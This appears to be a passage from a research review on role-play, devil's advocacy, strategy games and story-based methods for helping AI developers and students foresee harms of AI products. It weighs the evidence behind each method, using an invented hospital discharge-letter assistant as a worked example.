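Most people on a team about to launch a product presumably think it is safe. If a manager tells them to argue for its safety, they are like the students in the top row, and they will probably accept weak arguments for launching and reject good ones against it. Telling the same people to argue that the product is unsafe would put them in the bottom row, where students judged the arguments most evenly. Conversely, arguing for safety might make an engineer who already has doubts fairer to the evidence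 that the product is safe, but if she is the only person who has noticed a problem, the team could lose the person best placed to raise it.

This supports the proposal by Barrett and colleagues to have other people attack the developers' safety argument. For the same reason, someone other than the developers should decide whether the attack succeeded.

More recent work suggests that arguing an assigned side does change beliefs, at least for a while. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random. Debaters came to believe facts that favoured their side and grew more confident in its position. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of debate and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger. The 2019 version of the paper also reports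 that debaters became more willing to donate to causes aligned with their side. Even a developer who starts out neutral and argues the optimistic side as an exercise may therefore become sincerely optimistic without learning anything new about the product.

Colleagues can strengthen the effect. *Devil's advocate or advocate of oneself* (2001) reports two studies in which people who argued for their own view persuaded themselves more when it was the majority view, while people who argued against their own view persuaded themselves more when the assigned position belonged to a minority. The number and kind of arguments did not differ. An optimist on a team of optimists may therefore become more confident without finding better reasons, while a devil's advocate on a team that wants to launch is well placed to take her own objections seriously.

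Greenwald suggests that people may be impartial only towards new information, because on a familiar subject they have already learned replies to the other side. Developers who have worked on an assistant for two years have probably heard most of the usual objections, so an afternoon of arguing against the assistant may change their judgement less than it changed the students'.

### Assigned criticism compared with none

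Devil's advocates look more useful when compared with groups that have no built-in criticism. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions to a case problem and chose a better recommendation than groups using an expert-based approach without conflict. They also did better than groups using dialectical inquiry, in which the critic presents a rival plan as well as objections. These findings are compatible with Nemeth's if a devil's advocate is better than no critic but worse than a real dissenter.

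*Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) tested devil's advocacy on a problem that many product teams have. In a hidden profile, each member holds a different clue, and the group can find the best solution only by combining them. For instance, an engineer may know that an assistant sometimes drops lines from very long patient records, while a doctor knows that the longest records belong to the sickest patients, and neither fact is very alarming alone.

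Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. Waddell and colleagues therefore recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism. They also warn that the benefit may shrink when the crucial information is more deeply hidden.

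Nemeth's script kept the arguments equal, so the experiments isolated how listeners responded to them and didn't test what an assigned critic could find on her own. In harm elicitation, anything she finds counts, even if it inspires nobody else. But she may not find much, because people in the role can struggle to defend points they don't believe and their objections may be superficial as a result, according to the literature review in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026). The review also describes an experiment in which a devil's advocate powered by a language model improved a team's risk predictions under some conditions, so a critic may be useful even when nobody thinks it is sincere.

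Nemeth herself praises one form of assigned criticism. In an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes a practice at the investment firm Finchwood Capital. After the firm researches a stock and decides to buy it, its staff must spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then answer questions about it. Nemeth says this is "like a clone of authentic dissent".

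The counter-memo is also an assignment to argue against one's own side, but it need not conflict with Nemeth's experiments. They measured the people who listened, and she expects the memo to change the thinking of the people who write it. Greenwald's results make that plausible, because his students became more even-handed merely by expecting to argue the other side. Several days of work also leave more room for discovery than a few minutes of objections in a meeting. No one has measured the benefit, however. When Schlitz asked how the process had influenced the firm's performance, Nemeth explained why it should work but gave no results.

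### How close these tasks come to finding harms

Most of the groups in these experiments had to settle on an answer, such as a sum of money or a recommendation. A team looking for harms has to produce a list, and nobody can say in advance what belongs on it. Nemeth's management experiment is closest to this task, since participants had to think of as many solutions as they could. But they already knew the problem, whereas developers often fail because they don't know there is one. None of these studies counted distinct kinds of harm or had judges rate their severity.

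*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* similarly criticizes research on AI devil's advocates for concentrating on tasks with verifiable answers and on teams that don't design anything. It studies novice interaction designers whose proposals are challenged by an AI agent. This is closer to product development, but reconsidering a design is a broader aim than finding the people it could hurt.

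Dissenters in laboratory studies also risk little by speaking up. Nemeth's accomplice had no promotion to lose, and the employees in the study by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues were not voting against their own manager's launch. Like the premortem, an assigned role might be more useful in a company than in the laboratory, because it gives a person with real doubts an excuse to speak, even if her colleagues then take her less seriously.

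Schulz-Hardt and Greitemeyer identified disagreement before any discussion by asking people individually what they preferred, then put people with different answers in the same group. A product manager could do much the same by asking each person privately whether the assistant is ready to launch and including those who say no in the review. If everyone says yes, the team has no authentic dissent of its own. It could then bring in an outsider who objects, or have the people most convinced that the assistant is ready write the counter-memo.

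## Acting out an imagined future: a utopia workshop and an AI strategy game

Some designers and AI policy researchers have participants play people who live with a technology, or who run the governments and companies that shape it, and pursue those people's goals in earnest. Unlike a devil's advocate, no participant is assigned to attack a plan. If problems come up, it is usually because the characters' interests conflict.

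### A utopia with five inhabitants

In design fiction, designers draw or build objects from an imagined future so that people can react to them. Dörrenbächer, Laschke and colleagues (2020), in *Experiencing Utopia. A Positive Approach to Design Fiction*, object that most design fiction is ironic or dystopian, and that it often presents objects without showing the life around them. The public usually only watches while designers warn. Dörrenbächer and colleagues propose starting from an ideal instead, and they tried this in a workshop on sustainability with five participants.

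The participants first imagined living in an ideal sustainable society and completed the sentence "In a sustainable society I feel positive, because ...". They gave about 20 reasons, such as being able to help others with things they own, or spending more time with people than with things. The group then identified the feelings behind these answers, such as being closer to others, before discussing what technology could bring those feelings about. One participant proposed the Hyperpipe, a network connecting all households so that people could send one another physical goods.

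In the second step, the group acted out life with the Hyperpipe in an imaginary town called Smalltown, using a few simple props. A salesperson persuaded the mayor to invest in it, and a couple used it to send winter clothes to people who had asked for them, but then began to argue about which of their things to share. Dörrenbächer and colleagues report several such conflicts and say they sometimes had to reset or change the original idea to make everybody "(almost) happy again". They don't describe the changes, so it is hard to know whether the group improved the Hyperpipe or only made the story about it more pleasant.

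Finally, the participants assessed the technology in character on camera. The mayor recalled expecting the Hyperpipe to be expensive but thinking it might benefit a remote town. He said people enjoyed sharing things and sending gifts, but he increasingly had the impression that they rarely left their houses, and he wanted the town to change its habits "before public life dies in Smalltown".

One original reason for wanting this society was to spend more time with people. If the mayor is right, the Hyperpipe led people to spend less time together because it worked. A reviewer looking for faults in the pipe would have little reason to mention empty streets, and incident databases also miss this kind of slow harm. The complaint came from the character who had bought the system, not from an opponent.

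The workshop had five participants and no comparison group, though, so it is only an example of what can happen. People already worry that home delivery empties town centres, so the same five might have raised that concern if someone had asked them what could go wrong with the Hyperpipe. Participants also sincerely described a society they would like, acted in it in assigned roles, and then assessed the result from those roles. Any of these steps could have produced the mayor's complaint. A preparade, by comparison, ends before participants act out life after the success.

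### A Friday in the ideal hospital

The hypothetical team with the discharge-letter assistant could follow the same steps. Members might start by completing the sentence "Now that the assistant works perfectly, I like discharge day because ...". A doctor might say that she has time to sit down with her patients, and a ward manager might say that beds are free by noon. The team would then use these answers to build its ideal, in which every letter is accurate and complete and reaches the family doctor before the patient gets home.

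Then they act out a Friday. The hospital doctor signs a letter that correctly asks the family doctor to repeat a blood test within five days, review two new drugs and chase a scan result. The ward manager is delighted and sends six more patients home before lunch, each with an equally thorough letter. By mid-afternoon the engineer playing the family doctor has seven letters, 21 tasks and no extra time to do them.

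The facilitator now asks the characters who is unhappy. The family doctor says these are the best letters she has ever received, but she can't do everything requested in them. When hospital doctors had to type each request, they often found it quicker to arrange the test themselves. The patient says he assumed somebody would ring him about the blood test, which nobody has done although everyone has documented it.

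Checking the letters for errors would not reveal this harm, because they contain none. A premortem might also miss it if the team had to explain why the hospital switched the assistant off, since the hospital is happy with the assistant. Once the team finds the harm, it can change its ideal, for instance by having the hospital book tests before the patient leaves if they are due within a week. The team can then act out the Friday again, and the ward manager may now be the unhappy one, because booking tests slows down discharge.

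All this is invented, and it depends on somebody in the room knowing roughly how a family practice works. An engineer who doesn't know might play a contented doctor with time to spare and falsely reassure the team, so inviting a real family doctor would be safer.

### Presidents, chief executives and dice

Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) describe a much larger exercise, a role-play game, in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*. They built it partly to train AI developers and policy professionals to think about future social and ethical problems, and partly to explore how AI might develop. Over two years of development, they tested it at more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants.

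The game began as an unstructured role-play. Each player takes a role, such as a head of government, company executive, general or campaigner, and tries to bring about the world the character wants, within realistic limits. To stop players from being too cautious, Avin and colleagues suggest that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening.

A game usually lasts four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. In every turn the players negotiate, then take secret actions, then public ones. They might launch a research project, lobby a government, break up a technology company or recruit another team's researchers. The facilitator decides the results, sometimes using a random number, and describes the new state of the world at the start of the next turn.

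In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 in the game, unemployment was 17.1%, but most people were content because of social services such as a universal basic income. Sources had also confirmed that someone had developed artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can). Their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

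A debrief follows immediately. The facilitator reveals anything still secret, and the players judge how well their characters achieved their goals. They also name what surprised them and record where they disagree with the facilitator's decisions. Avin and colleagues consider this crucial, because the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge would otherwise go unchallenged. Players in the debrief assess their characters as themselves, whereas the mayor of Smalltown gave his verdict in character. A team looking for harms could have players first complain in character, then consider as themselves whether the complaints are realistic.

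Avin and colleagues later developed a semi-structured version with eight fixed roles. The United States and China each have a president and a defence chief, and Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent each have a chief executive and a head of AI research. Every organisation has a limited supply of "talent" to assign to technologies and products, and rolls one die for each unit it assigns. More advanced technologies become available only after simpler ones. AI's side effects on the rest of the world affect a measure of global instability called "world chaos".

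The choice of roles affects which harms come up. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on powerful actors rather than marginalised ones. In Smalltown, a harm can come up as a resident's complaint. In the semi-structured game, nobody plays a person who loses a job or gets a wrong diagnosis, so such harms tend to appear as a rise in world chaos or a line in the facilitator's update. A developer who plays this game will probably learn more about rival companies than about users.

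### Why act it out at all

Avin and colleagues argue against replacing role-play with the quicker option of just thinking about how other people would behave. They cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting decisions in conflicts. Both experts and novices forecast badly when asked only to imagine themselves in the other person's position. Groups that took on the roles and interacted predicted the real decisions much more accurately.

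If this holds for harms too, an engineer who plays the family doctor opposite a keen ward manager should discover more harms than one who sits at a desk and imagines the doctor. But predicting what the parties to a conflict will decide is a narrower task than finding harms. In the invented hospital, the blood test is missed without anyone deciding to skip it.

Roles also bias the people who play them. Avin and colleagues cite an experiment by Babcock and others in which participants interpreted the same briefing differently depending on their assigned role. Greenwald similarly found that students judged arguments more favourably once they expected to defend them. Such bias is a problem for a single reviewer, but it can help a group with varied roles, because each player looks for what matters to a different character. Avin and colleagues therefore recommend large and diverse groups.

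### What the players did

Avin and colleagues list 21 topics that came up in at least one unstructured game, including espionage, unemployment, disinformation, surveillance, religion and the environment. A single game often touched on five or more. This is the closest they come to reporting harm coverage, but several of the topics, such as international agreements, are not harms, and there is no record of what the players would have listed before playing.

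They also describe early patterns from a small number of semi-structured games. Many players knew little about what a technology executive or the head of an AI lab does, and the number of research options overwhelmed some of them. In almost all games, players put as many resources as they could into more advanced AI, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had already caused trouble. Cooperation on safety helped everyone, and players often could not reach a good outcome without it.

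The designers wrote the rules and the facilitator decides the results, so a player who learns that last lesson, that racing ends badly, has partly learned what the designers think. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a web page by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, where Avin works, the game is meant to make radical change from AI and its risks feel more plausible, and to teach lessons from research on AI governance. Those are reasonable aims for teaching, and classroom role-play can serve them too, but a facilitator who announces an accident has supplied the harm instead of eliciting it from the players.

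Players' choices are more informative. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024; published in *Futures*, 2025) looks back on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024 and reports that no team delayed a deployment over safety. These players had come to a workshop about the risks of advanced AI, so most of them almost certainly knew the risks existed. The game developers in the premortem study likewise seldom acted on a main risk they had named.

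The result may exaggerate how reckless people are, because players lose nothing if an imaginary product hurts someone, and the designers built in competition for scarce talent to create tension. Only four of the 43 games were with AI companies, too few to show much about how developers behave. But a company could use a game like this to find out whether staff who can name a harm would hold back a product because of it.

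### Nobody has published a test

CSER claims that the game creates futures that non-experts would be unlikely to imagine without it. This is close to a definition of harm elicitation, and the claim should be testable, but almost all the published evidence comes from people who designed or run the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had forms from facilitators for only 17 of the 43 games, and they describe their evidence about effects on players as "facilitator impressions".

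The trustees of Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that has overseen the game since 2022, acknowledge in its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024) that they have yet to formally publish what they learned from impact evaluations going back to 2019. They estimate that about 150 people played in the 18 months to April 2024. They list a paper on players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour as in preparation, and plan to bring in outside evaluators. Avin chairs the charity and may receive a fee for facilitating. On its page, CSER mentions surveys of players before and after the game, with publications to follow "shortly", but no results from them seem to have appeared.

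Surveys of that kind would help, but they would not be enough to show that role-play itself makes a difference. A session now takes about four hours, and people who spend that long on the future of AI will probably name more risks afterwards whether they role-play or listen to a lecture. A fair test would need a second group that discussed the same material for the same amount of time without roles. Judges who did not know which group was which could then compare the range of harms each group identified.

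It is hard to say how often anyone runs such a test. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich et al., 2025) systematically reviewed 59 papers, published between January 2015 and January 2025, that used imagined scenarios to explore the effects of new technologies. Anticipating threats was the main aim of only ten. The largest group, 22 papers, aimed to learn what users and other affected people need and value.

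Barnett and colleagues recorded how each study evaluated its scenarios, but by this they mean who judged the stories, such as experts or lay people. They don't report how many studies tested whether the exercise helped people foresee more than they otherwise would. Perhaps they would have added a category for this if many papers had run such a test, although their own questions were about aims and participation.

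Their review also misses a good deal of relevant work. They excluded 167 of their 555 initial records because these were not full research papers, a rule that would also exclude short position papers like *Experiencing Utopia*. They also did not include "role-play" in their search terms, though they did find a role-playing game by Merrill that helps software developers identify security threats.

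When the review discusses whether an exercise was useful, it relies mostly on what researchers and participants said about it. In a study by Ehsan and others, which used scenarios to help people foresee AI harms, one participant asked, "Why the heck didn't we think like this before?" Avin and colleagues report that most of their players wanted to play again. Enthusiasm matters if a company wants its staff to attend, but people can enjoy an exercise without noticing anything new.

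A study by Nunes and others, also in the review, suggests that written lists can mislead as well. Participants working with model cards deliberated about the ethics of their development decisions but recorded only the decisions they considered ethical. The model cards that Rao and colleagues analysed may therefore understate what developers had thought about. Anyone testing a role-play should record the conversation too, because a team may raise a harm in character and then leave it off the list.

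## Role-play in engineering and computing ethics courses

University teachers use role-play with students who may go on to build AI systems. A computing student may have to write a television episode about a technology that goes wrong, sell a harmful product to a wicked manager, review a product as a customer, or sit on an ethics committee. Each task gives the student a different stance and probably makes some harms easier to think of than others.

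Studies of these role-play exercises offer plenty of evidence that students enjoy them, weak evidence that students reason better during the course, and almost no evidence on whether they later find and prevent harms at work.

### Writing the disaster

Most episodes of the television series *Black Mirror* take a current technology a step further and show the harm it could do. Casey Fiesler, who teaches technology ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, turned the format into a classroom exercise, the Black Mirror Writers Room. Small groups pick a technology or an issue such as algorithmic bias. They discuss how the technology might develop, what harm could result, and whose story would best warn the people who build it. Then they write a blurb for the episode on a slide that looks like a Netflix page. When the groups share their episodes, they also discuss how to prevent the future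 they have described, which is called a "Light Mirror".

Dozens of instructors have used the exercise. Klassen and Fiesler (2022), in *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination*, interviewed 12 who had taught it or something similar. The instructors described students' stories about surveillance, health, work and COVID-19. In one, an autistic applicant who doesn't make eye contact fails an AI job interview and can never get a job. In another, a medical app has replaced human diagnosis but fails to recognise a pandemic. Job loss was a common theme, although the model cards that Rao and colleagues analysed hardly mention socioeconomic harm. One instructor thought the students were expressing anxiety about their own job prospects.

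If he is right, the exercise mostly brings out what students already know or fear. Gender came up several times in the instructors' examples, but none of their specific stories involved race, and most instructors said they had few students of colour. Morgan Ames, one of the 12, had seen something similar as a user experience designer, when the people she watched almost always imagined a user as white and middle-class. She added that students from minorities sometimes keep quiet to avoid standing out. A group may therefore include someone who has experienced a harm and still leave it out of the episode.

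Klassen and Fiesler recruited most of their interviewees from people who had added their names to a list of the exercise's users or posted about it, which enthusiasts are more likely to do. They also didn't test any students. Their interviews are therefore a good source on what students write, but not on whether the writing teaches them to find harms.

### Pitching the harmful product

In value sensitive design, designers choose early which human values, such as fairness or privacy, a technology should serve. OERSI's *Anti-Value Sensitive Design*, an entry in an index of open teaching materials, describes an exercise that reverses the method. After several lessons on value sensitive design, students replace each value with its opposite, so that fairness becomes unfairness, and pitch the resulting design to an "Evil Boss". The entry recommends the exercise as a humorous way to see why values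 matter, but gives no participant numbers or results. OERSI's *Designing an Irresponsible Innovation* describes a related exercise in which groups invent an irresponsible product to find out which values are at stake in a technology, such as one they are about to write an essay on.

Students asked to pitch the discharge-letter assistant to the Evil Boss might propose letters that steer patients towards the hospital's own private clinic or hide the number for complaints. A real hospital might be tempted to do either, and a team checking the drafts for errors would probably not think of these harms. Practice in imagining deliberate harm could be useful, since developers write little about malicious use in their model cards. But students who set out to build an unfair product look for harms that somebody wants, so they would probably miss unintended ones, such as doctors no longer reading the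 drafts because they are nearly always right.

*Anti-Heroes* (2024) describes a card deck that lets designers role-play both manipulative and value-centred characters. Twelve cards have an "Anti-Hero" on one face and a "Hero" on the other, and three more carry questions for reflection. The deck's makers tested it with four groups of three design students and revised it based on the sessions. Greenwald's students became fairer judges when they expected to argue the opposite view. Switching roles could likewise help players judge a design more fairly, but 12 playtesters are too few to show that.

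In *Propaganda or Exposure?*, Petrovska and Hopkins (2026) describe a five-week assignment for first-year software engineering students at Swansea University, who have jobs and attend one day a week. Groups of four or five each made a news reel of four one-minute videos about a fictional country that has advanced technology but suffers from its misuse. The reel could either expose the country's problems or pretend to support the government's propaganda.

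Petrovska and Hopkins classified 13 of the videos. Nine were "state-sponsored", ranging from exaggerated propaganda to fairly neutral reports, and four were exposures. The propaganda was more playful and imaginative. In one video, the state made happiness obligatory and introduced technology to monitor people's emotions.

Petrovska and Hopkins listed the topics of the two kinds of video but didn't compare the insights in them. The state-sponsored videos dealt with social scoring, surveillance, disinformation and cybersecurity, while the exposures dealt with location tracking, AI and robots in medical care, social media's effect on mental health, and cybersecurity. Perhaps propaganda leads students to think about abuses of power, while exposure leads them to think about harm to individuals. One group's taste could also explain the difference, because the students chose both their topics and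 their stance, and a class of 18 in groups of four or five makes only four groups.

The video about happiness comes close to an optimistic stance, because the monitoring works as the government hopes and people suffer as a result. However, the joke depends on students already knowing what is wrong with compulsory happiness. Mock propaganda may therefore help students express a harm vividly but not discover one.

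### Reviewing the product as somebody else

Microsoft made the game Judgment Call for technology professionals, who play the roles of people affected by a product. UXP2's *Judgment Call The Game*, a page in an online collection of ethics methods, describes the steps. A team chooses a real product or a fictional scenario, then lists who it affects directly, who it affects indirectly and who it excludes. Players draw cards that give them a stakeholder, an ethical principle and a rating, and write a product review to match. They then share and discuss the reviews.

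In a game from Microsoft's *Responsible innovation* toolkit for product teams, each player describes the impact and harm that a technology could have from a stakeholder's point of view. Microsoft's designers explain in *Responsible innovation the next wave of design thinking* that they chose a game because games can help create safe spaces. This reasoning resembles Klein's case for the premortem, since an engineer who doesn't want to criticise a colleague's product can do so in the role of an annoyed customer.

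A player in the discharge-letter team might draw cards for the family doctor, privacy and four stars out of five. Writing as the doctor, she could praise the letters as clear and prompt but still identify a harm, since they include each patient's full psychiatric history and her receptionist opens the post. Because players draw their ratings from a deck, a researcher could test the effect of optimism by comparing the harms in favourable and unfavourable reviews.

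The principles on the cards are Microsoft's: fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, inclusion, and accountability. A harm that fits none of them well, such as lost jobs, may not come up unless a player thinks of it without a prompt. Boyarskaya and colleagues had the same concern about checklists.

In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) adapted Judgment Call for students and added AI players. They divided 45 undergraduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics into 15 groups of three. Each group imagined designing a lens with a tiny camera that improves memory, an idea from a *Black Mirror* episode. Three agents running on GPT-4o joined the discussion. One played a social welfare student who worried about people being left out, another a philosophy student who stressed duties and worst cases, and the third an engineering student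 who looked for practical solutions. A fourth agent kept time, managed turns and summarised ideas. In about an hour, the groups identified stakeholders, wrote reviews in their assigned roles, picked out problems and proposed solutions.

In one group, a student named the product's data manager as a stakeholder without much thought. Another student assumed the point was obvious and didn't ask about it. When an agent asked the first student what he meant, he explained that a data manager could access users' information without permission and misuse it.

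The agents were less useful as critics. They tended to accept whatever students said unless it was outrageous, such as a claim that engineers needn't care about ethics. The students wanted more opposition, and they rated their human peers above the agents for contribution, diversity and influence. Even so, they addressed 59 of their 74 questions (about 80%) to agents, compared with the 60% that an even spread among the other participants would have produced. Students said it was less awkward to question an AI than a classmate. A product team that adds agents to its review might find the discussion easier but hear less of its own members' authentic dissent.

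### Acting as an ethics reviewer

Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, have participants play ethics reviewers who must judge a fictional AI project and recommend changes. One of the projects is NeverAlone, an AI companion for families with children. A session lasts three hours and includes half an hour of theory, 90 minutes of group work and a final discussion. After reading the project description, each group has four tasks:

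1. Use a checklist to find ethical issues, then select the most serious and complex.
2. Match each issue to one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group.
3. Choose up to eight measures to address the issues, mainly from a long list of suggestions.
4. Look for conflicts between requirements, for example between oversight and privacy.

Prégent and Grinbaum ran 11 pilot sessions between April and October 2026 with 432 people, 250 of them engineering students in France. Eight sessions, with 379 people, included a mock review. The other three used short ethical dilemmas or a related exercise in which participants play the designers of a system.

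Participants' professions seemed to affect what they noticed. Those with legal training soon raised privacy and discrimination, while many AI researchers and engineers began with robustness and safety. Policymakers and people from civil society often started with discrimination and well-being. Technical experts tended to spend most of their time on one striking technical problem and could miss other concerns. In the reviewers' version, participants often wanted to address everything and selected dozens of issues or measures.

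The assigned role could explain this, but engineers mostly played designers and ethics experts played reviewers, so the effects of role and profession are hard to separate. The engineering students who acted as reviewers might have helped separate them, but Prégent and Grinbaum recorded their observations informally and measured no learning outcomes. Still, if profession matters this much, a company that wants a longer list of distinct harms should probably invite a lawyer and a patient advocate before it asks its engineers to play them.

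The checklist and the trainers' guides also make it hard to know what participants would have found by themselves. The guides give examples of issues so that facilitators can make sure nobody overlooks an important one. That makes sense in a lesson, but if the facilitator suggests a harm, there is no evidence that playing a reviewer helps participants notice it.

### Dramatic harms and ordinary ones

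Students who have to write a gripping episode have a reason to choose a dramatic harm, such as a police state, over an everyday one, such as a web form that rejects people's surnames. Seo and colleagues report a related criticism that many ethics courses rely on rare and extreme disasters. This makes ethics look like an occasional emergency, and students struggle to connect it with the ordinary design work they are learning to do. They cite earlier work that recommends role-play as a remedy because it can use realistic and varied situations, although Seo and colleagues took their own scenario from *Black Mirror*.

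The same problem would matter in a company, where a team that imagines only dystopias might miss the gradual harms that incident databases also miss.

Teachers who have used the Writers Room report that students start from an existing technology and that many of their stories are about well-meant products that fall short, with no villain. One instructor found so many of the scenarios close to current technology that he wished he had spent longer discussing them afterwards. What counts as a dystopia depends on the student. Neil Ernst, who teaches at the University of Victoria in Canada, pointed out that some students may come from places where the secret police already use facial recognition, so he would take care when asking a class to imagine it.

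The Light Mirror is the best-known response to complaints that dystopias are gloomy and dramatic, but it addresses the gloom better than the drama. Students discuss how to prevent a harm only after they have chosen it, so they don't discuss dull harms that nobody chose. For the discharge-letter assistant, a group would probably rather write about software that secretly denies treatment to expensive patients than about a family doctor with too many blood tests to arrange. A discussion after the exercise could do more. One instructor suggested showing students what their stories reveal about their shared fears, and a teacher could also ask which harms they rejected because they would make bad television.

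Satire can deal with ordinary harms as well. Padiyath, Nelson-Fromm and Ericson (2023), in *Critiquing Computing Artifacts through Programming Satirical Python Scripts*, ran an hour-long session in three programmes with 51 school and community college students, most of them from groups underrepresented in computing. The students recalled times when software had failed to account for who they were, then learned enough Python to write a satirical script about one. Their instructor's example was a program that asks for the user's name and rejects anything except John, Jacob, Sam, Emily or Hannah. He was exaggerating a harm he had experienced, as word processors often "correct" his name.

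Prégent and Grinbaum's exercise for designers also includes an undramatic failure that a taxi company could easily let happen. The boot of a self-driving taxi fails to open at an airport, and the taxi drives off with a passenger's suitcase and medication still inside. The company records the suitcase as a "lost item", and he gets it back two days later.

These cases show that teachers can steer a class towards ordinary harms. Testing whether dystopian stories distract people from these harms requires an experiment that counts the harms people name with and without such stories.

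### Enjoyment, reasoning and later work

Students mostly like these exercises. The instructors Klassen and Fiesler interviewed overwhelmingly called the Writers Room fun and creative, and one contrasted it with a required ethics class that students found "pretty dry". In sessions run by Padiyath and colleagues, 80% of students enjoyed turning their experiences into satirical scripts, though only about half produced one.

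Enjoyable exercises can help get ethics into courses that would otherwise leave it out. For example, a machine learning instructor was reluctant to lecture on ethics but was comfortable running the Writers Room.

Seo and colleagues report the largest improvement in reasoning. Students rated themselves before and after the discussion on statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions". Their ratings rose by 1.43 standard deviations for awareness of ethical issues and 1.28 for reasoning about consequences, both very large effects by the usual convention. Depending on the formula used, the standard deviation is either that of the students' changes in rating or that of the ratings themselves.

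These are students' ratings of their own abilities, though, and people who have just spent an hour discussing ethics have a reason to rate themselves higher. Seo and colleagues had no control group. They explain that removing the agents would also change the size of the discussion, and that a comparison with a lecture couldn't rule out the effect of novelty. The study still needed the same comparison as the AI strategy game, a group that discussed the same material without roles. The team kept logs of the discussions, which judges could use to count the distinct harms that students raised.

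Results from other courses are no stronger. Of the 13 Swansea students who answered the survey, eight agreed that the assignment had largely developed their understanding of legal, social, ethical and professional issues, four disagreed and one was neutral. Seven thought they had become better at taking minutes. Petrovska and Hopkins caution that students may misjudge their own skills or write what they think the lecturer wants to read. The University of Groningen's *Making ethical tensions tangible in speech technology education* reports that students in a speech technology course that combined role-play with a game also felt more confident and more aware of their work's effect on society. Greater confidence could help them speak up but could also make them too sure that they have noticed everything.

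Evidence about participants' later work is even scarcer. Klassen and Fiesler doubt that a single session of the Writers Room has a deep or permanent effect, but hope that repeated exercises will. Seo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that short-term gains from ethics training don't necessarily last. Prégent and Grinbaum leave for future research the question of whether their training helps people deal with ethical issues in real designs.

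The World Economic Forum (2021) found that tools for thinking about ethics were "key to helping to change behaviours" at Microsoft. The game Judgment Call was one of these tools, but the finding also covers impact assessments, a workshop and a panel called Community Jury, so it does not show how much the game contributed.

Classroom exercises can also easily leave out the obstacles people face at work. *Leveling Up to Responsible AI Through Simulations* (Kelts and Sharma, 2024) recommends simulations partly because people build AI in complicated corporate and regulatory settings. A student who writes a dystopia practises imagining a harm, but not telling a manager that fixing it will delay the launch.

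Researchers could fairly easily study how two of these courses affect participants' work. The Swansea students spend most of the week at their jobs, so researchers could ask students from the years before and after the video assignment replaced an essay what harms they had raised at work since the course, and what their employers had done about them. The ethics experts and committee members in Prégent and Grinbaum's pilots assess real projects, so independent judges could compare the range of harms in the reviews they wrote before and after the training.

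## Stories and instructions: experiments on the harms people identify

Studies of classroom role-play mostly asked students how much they thought they had learned. A few research teams instead recorded the harms people named with and without reading a story, then sorted those harms by type. Another team varied the instructions for attacking an AI model and measured how often the attacks worked.

### Stories for people who think responsible AI doesn't concern them

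Companies use the term "responsible AI" for work on a system's fairness, safety and effects on people. Volunteers for studies of responsible AI tools tend to care about the subject already, so Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, set out to reach people who don't. They first spent about 22 hours observing meetings at a technology organisation that had templates, training and an active governance team for responsible AI. Most of the data scientists ignored all three. One said the project had no responsible AI concerns, and another team filled in the templates afterwards, just to show clients that it had complied.

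The researchers suspected that news coverage had led data scientists to think of responsible AI as a matter of race and gender, and so as irrelevant to most of their projects. They therefore designed stories that would be harder to dismiss, using ideas from *Made to Stick*, a book by Chip and Dan Heath about why people remember some messages. A "sticky" story has five qualities:

- it is surprising, so the harm is not one the reader expects
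- it is concrete, with particular people and events
- the harm is severe
- it is relevant, because it concerns the reader's own system
- it adds diversity, so that a set of stories covers different harms and different victims

In one example, David is the only employee who uses a building's accessible lift. Maintenance software detects that the lift gets little use and delays its repairs so that busier lifts are fixed first. During the annual shareholder meeting, the lift breaks down and traps David for hours. The harm is easy to overlook because the software worked as its makers intended.

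GPT-4o writes the stories from a participant's description of their system. The program pairs types of harm with people the system could affect, including those a developer would probably forget. It then replaces predictable drafts and picks the two most severe stories. As a baseline, the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for stories of about the same length. GPT-4o also rated both sets, with some checks by hand. It rated 78% of the program's "sticky" stories surprising, compared with 35% of the baseline stories. It rated all the sticky stories concrete, but only 2% of the baseline stories. The sticky stories did slightly worse on relevance (89% against 98%) because some were too dramatic.

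For the experiment, Nahar and colleagues advertised a study on evaluating machine learning models in general, and screened out people who were very interested in responsible AI. They analysed results from 29 practitioners. Each practitioner filled in two parts of Microsoft's responsible AI impact assessment for a project of their own. Everyone did the first part without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly gave each person either two baseline stories or two sticky ones.

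| Average per person | Baseline group, no stories | Baseline group, with stories | Sticky group, no stories | Sticky group, with stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the task | 7.5 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Harm categories | 1.23 | 0.31 new | 0.81 | 1.38 new |
| Harm subcategories | 1.38 | 0.54 new | 1.06 | 1.88 new |

People who read sticky stories added about 4.5 times as many new categories and 3.5 times as many new subcategories as people who read baseline stories. The difference in categories is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002, after allowing for each person's first task, experience and attitude). According to the paper's introduction, sticky stories also increased the time spent tenfold, but in the results the sticky group took twice as long as the baseline group.

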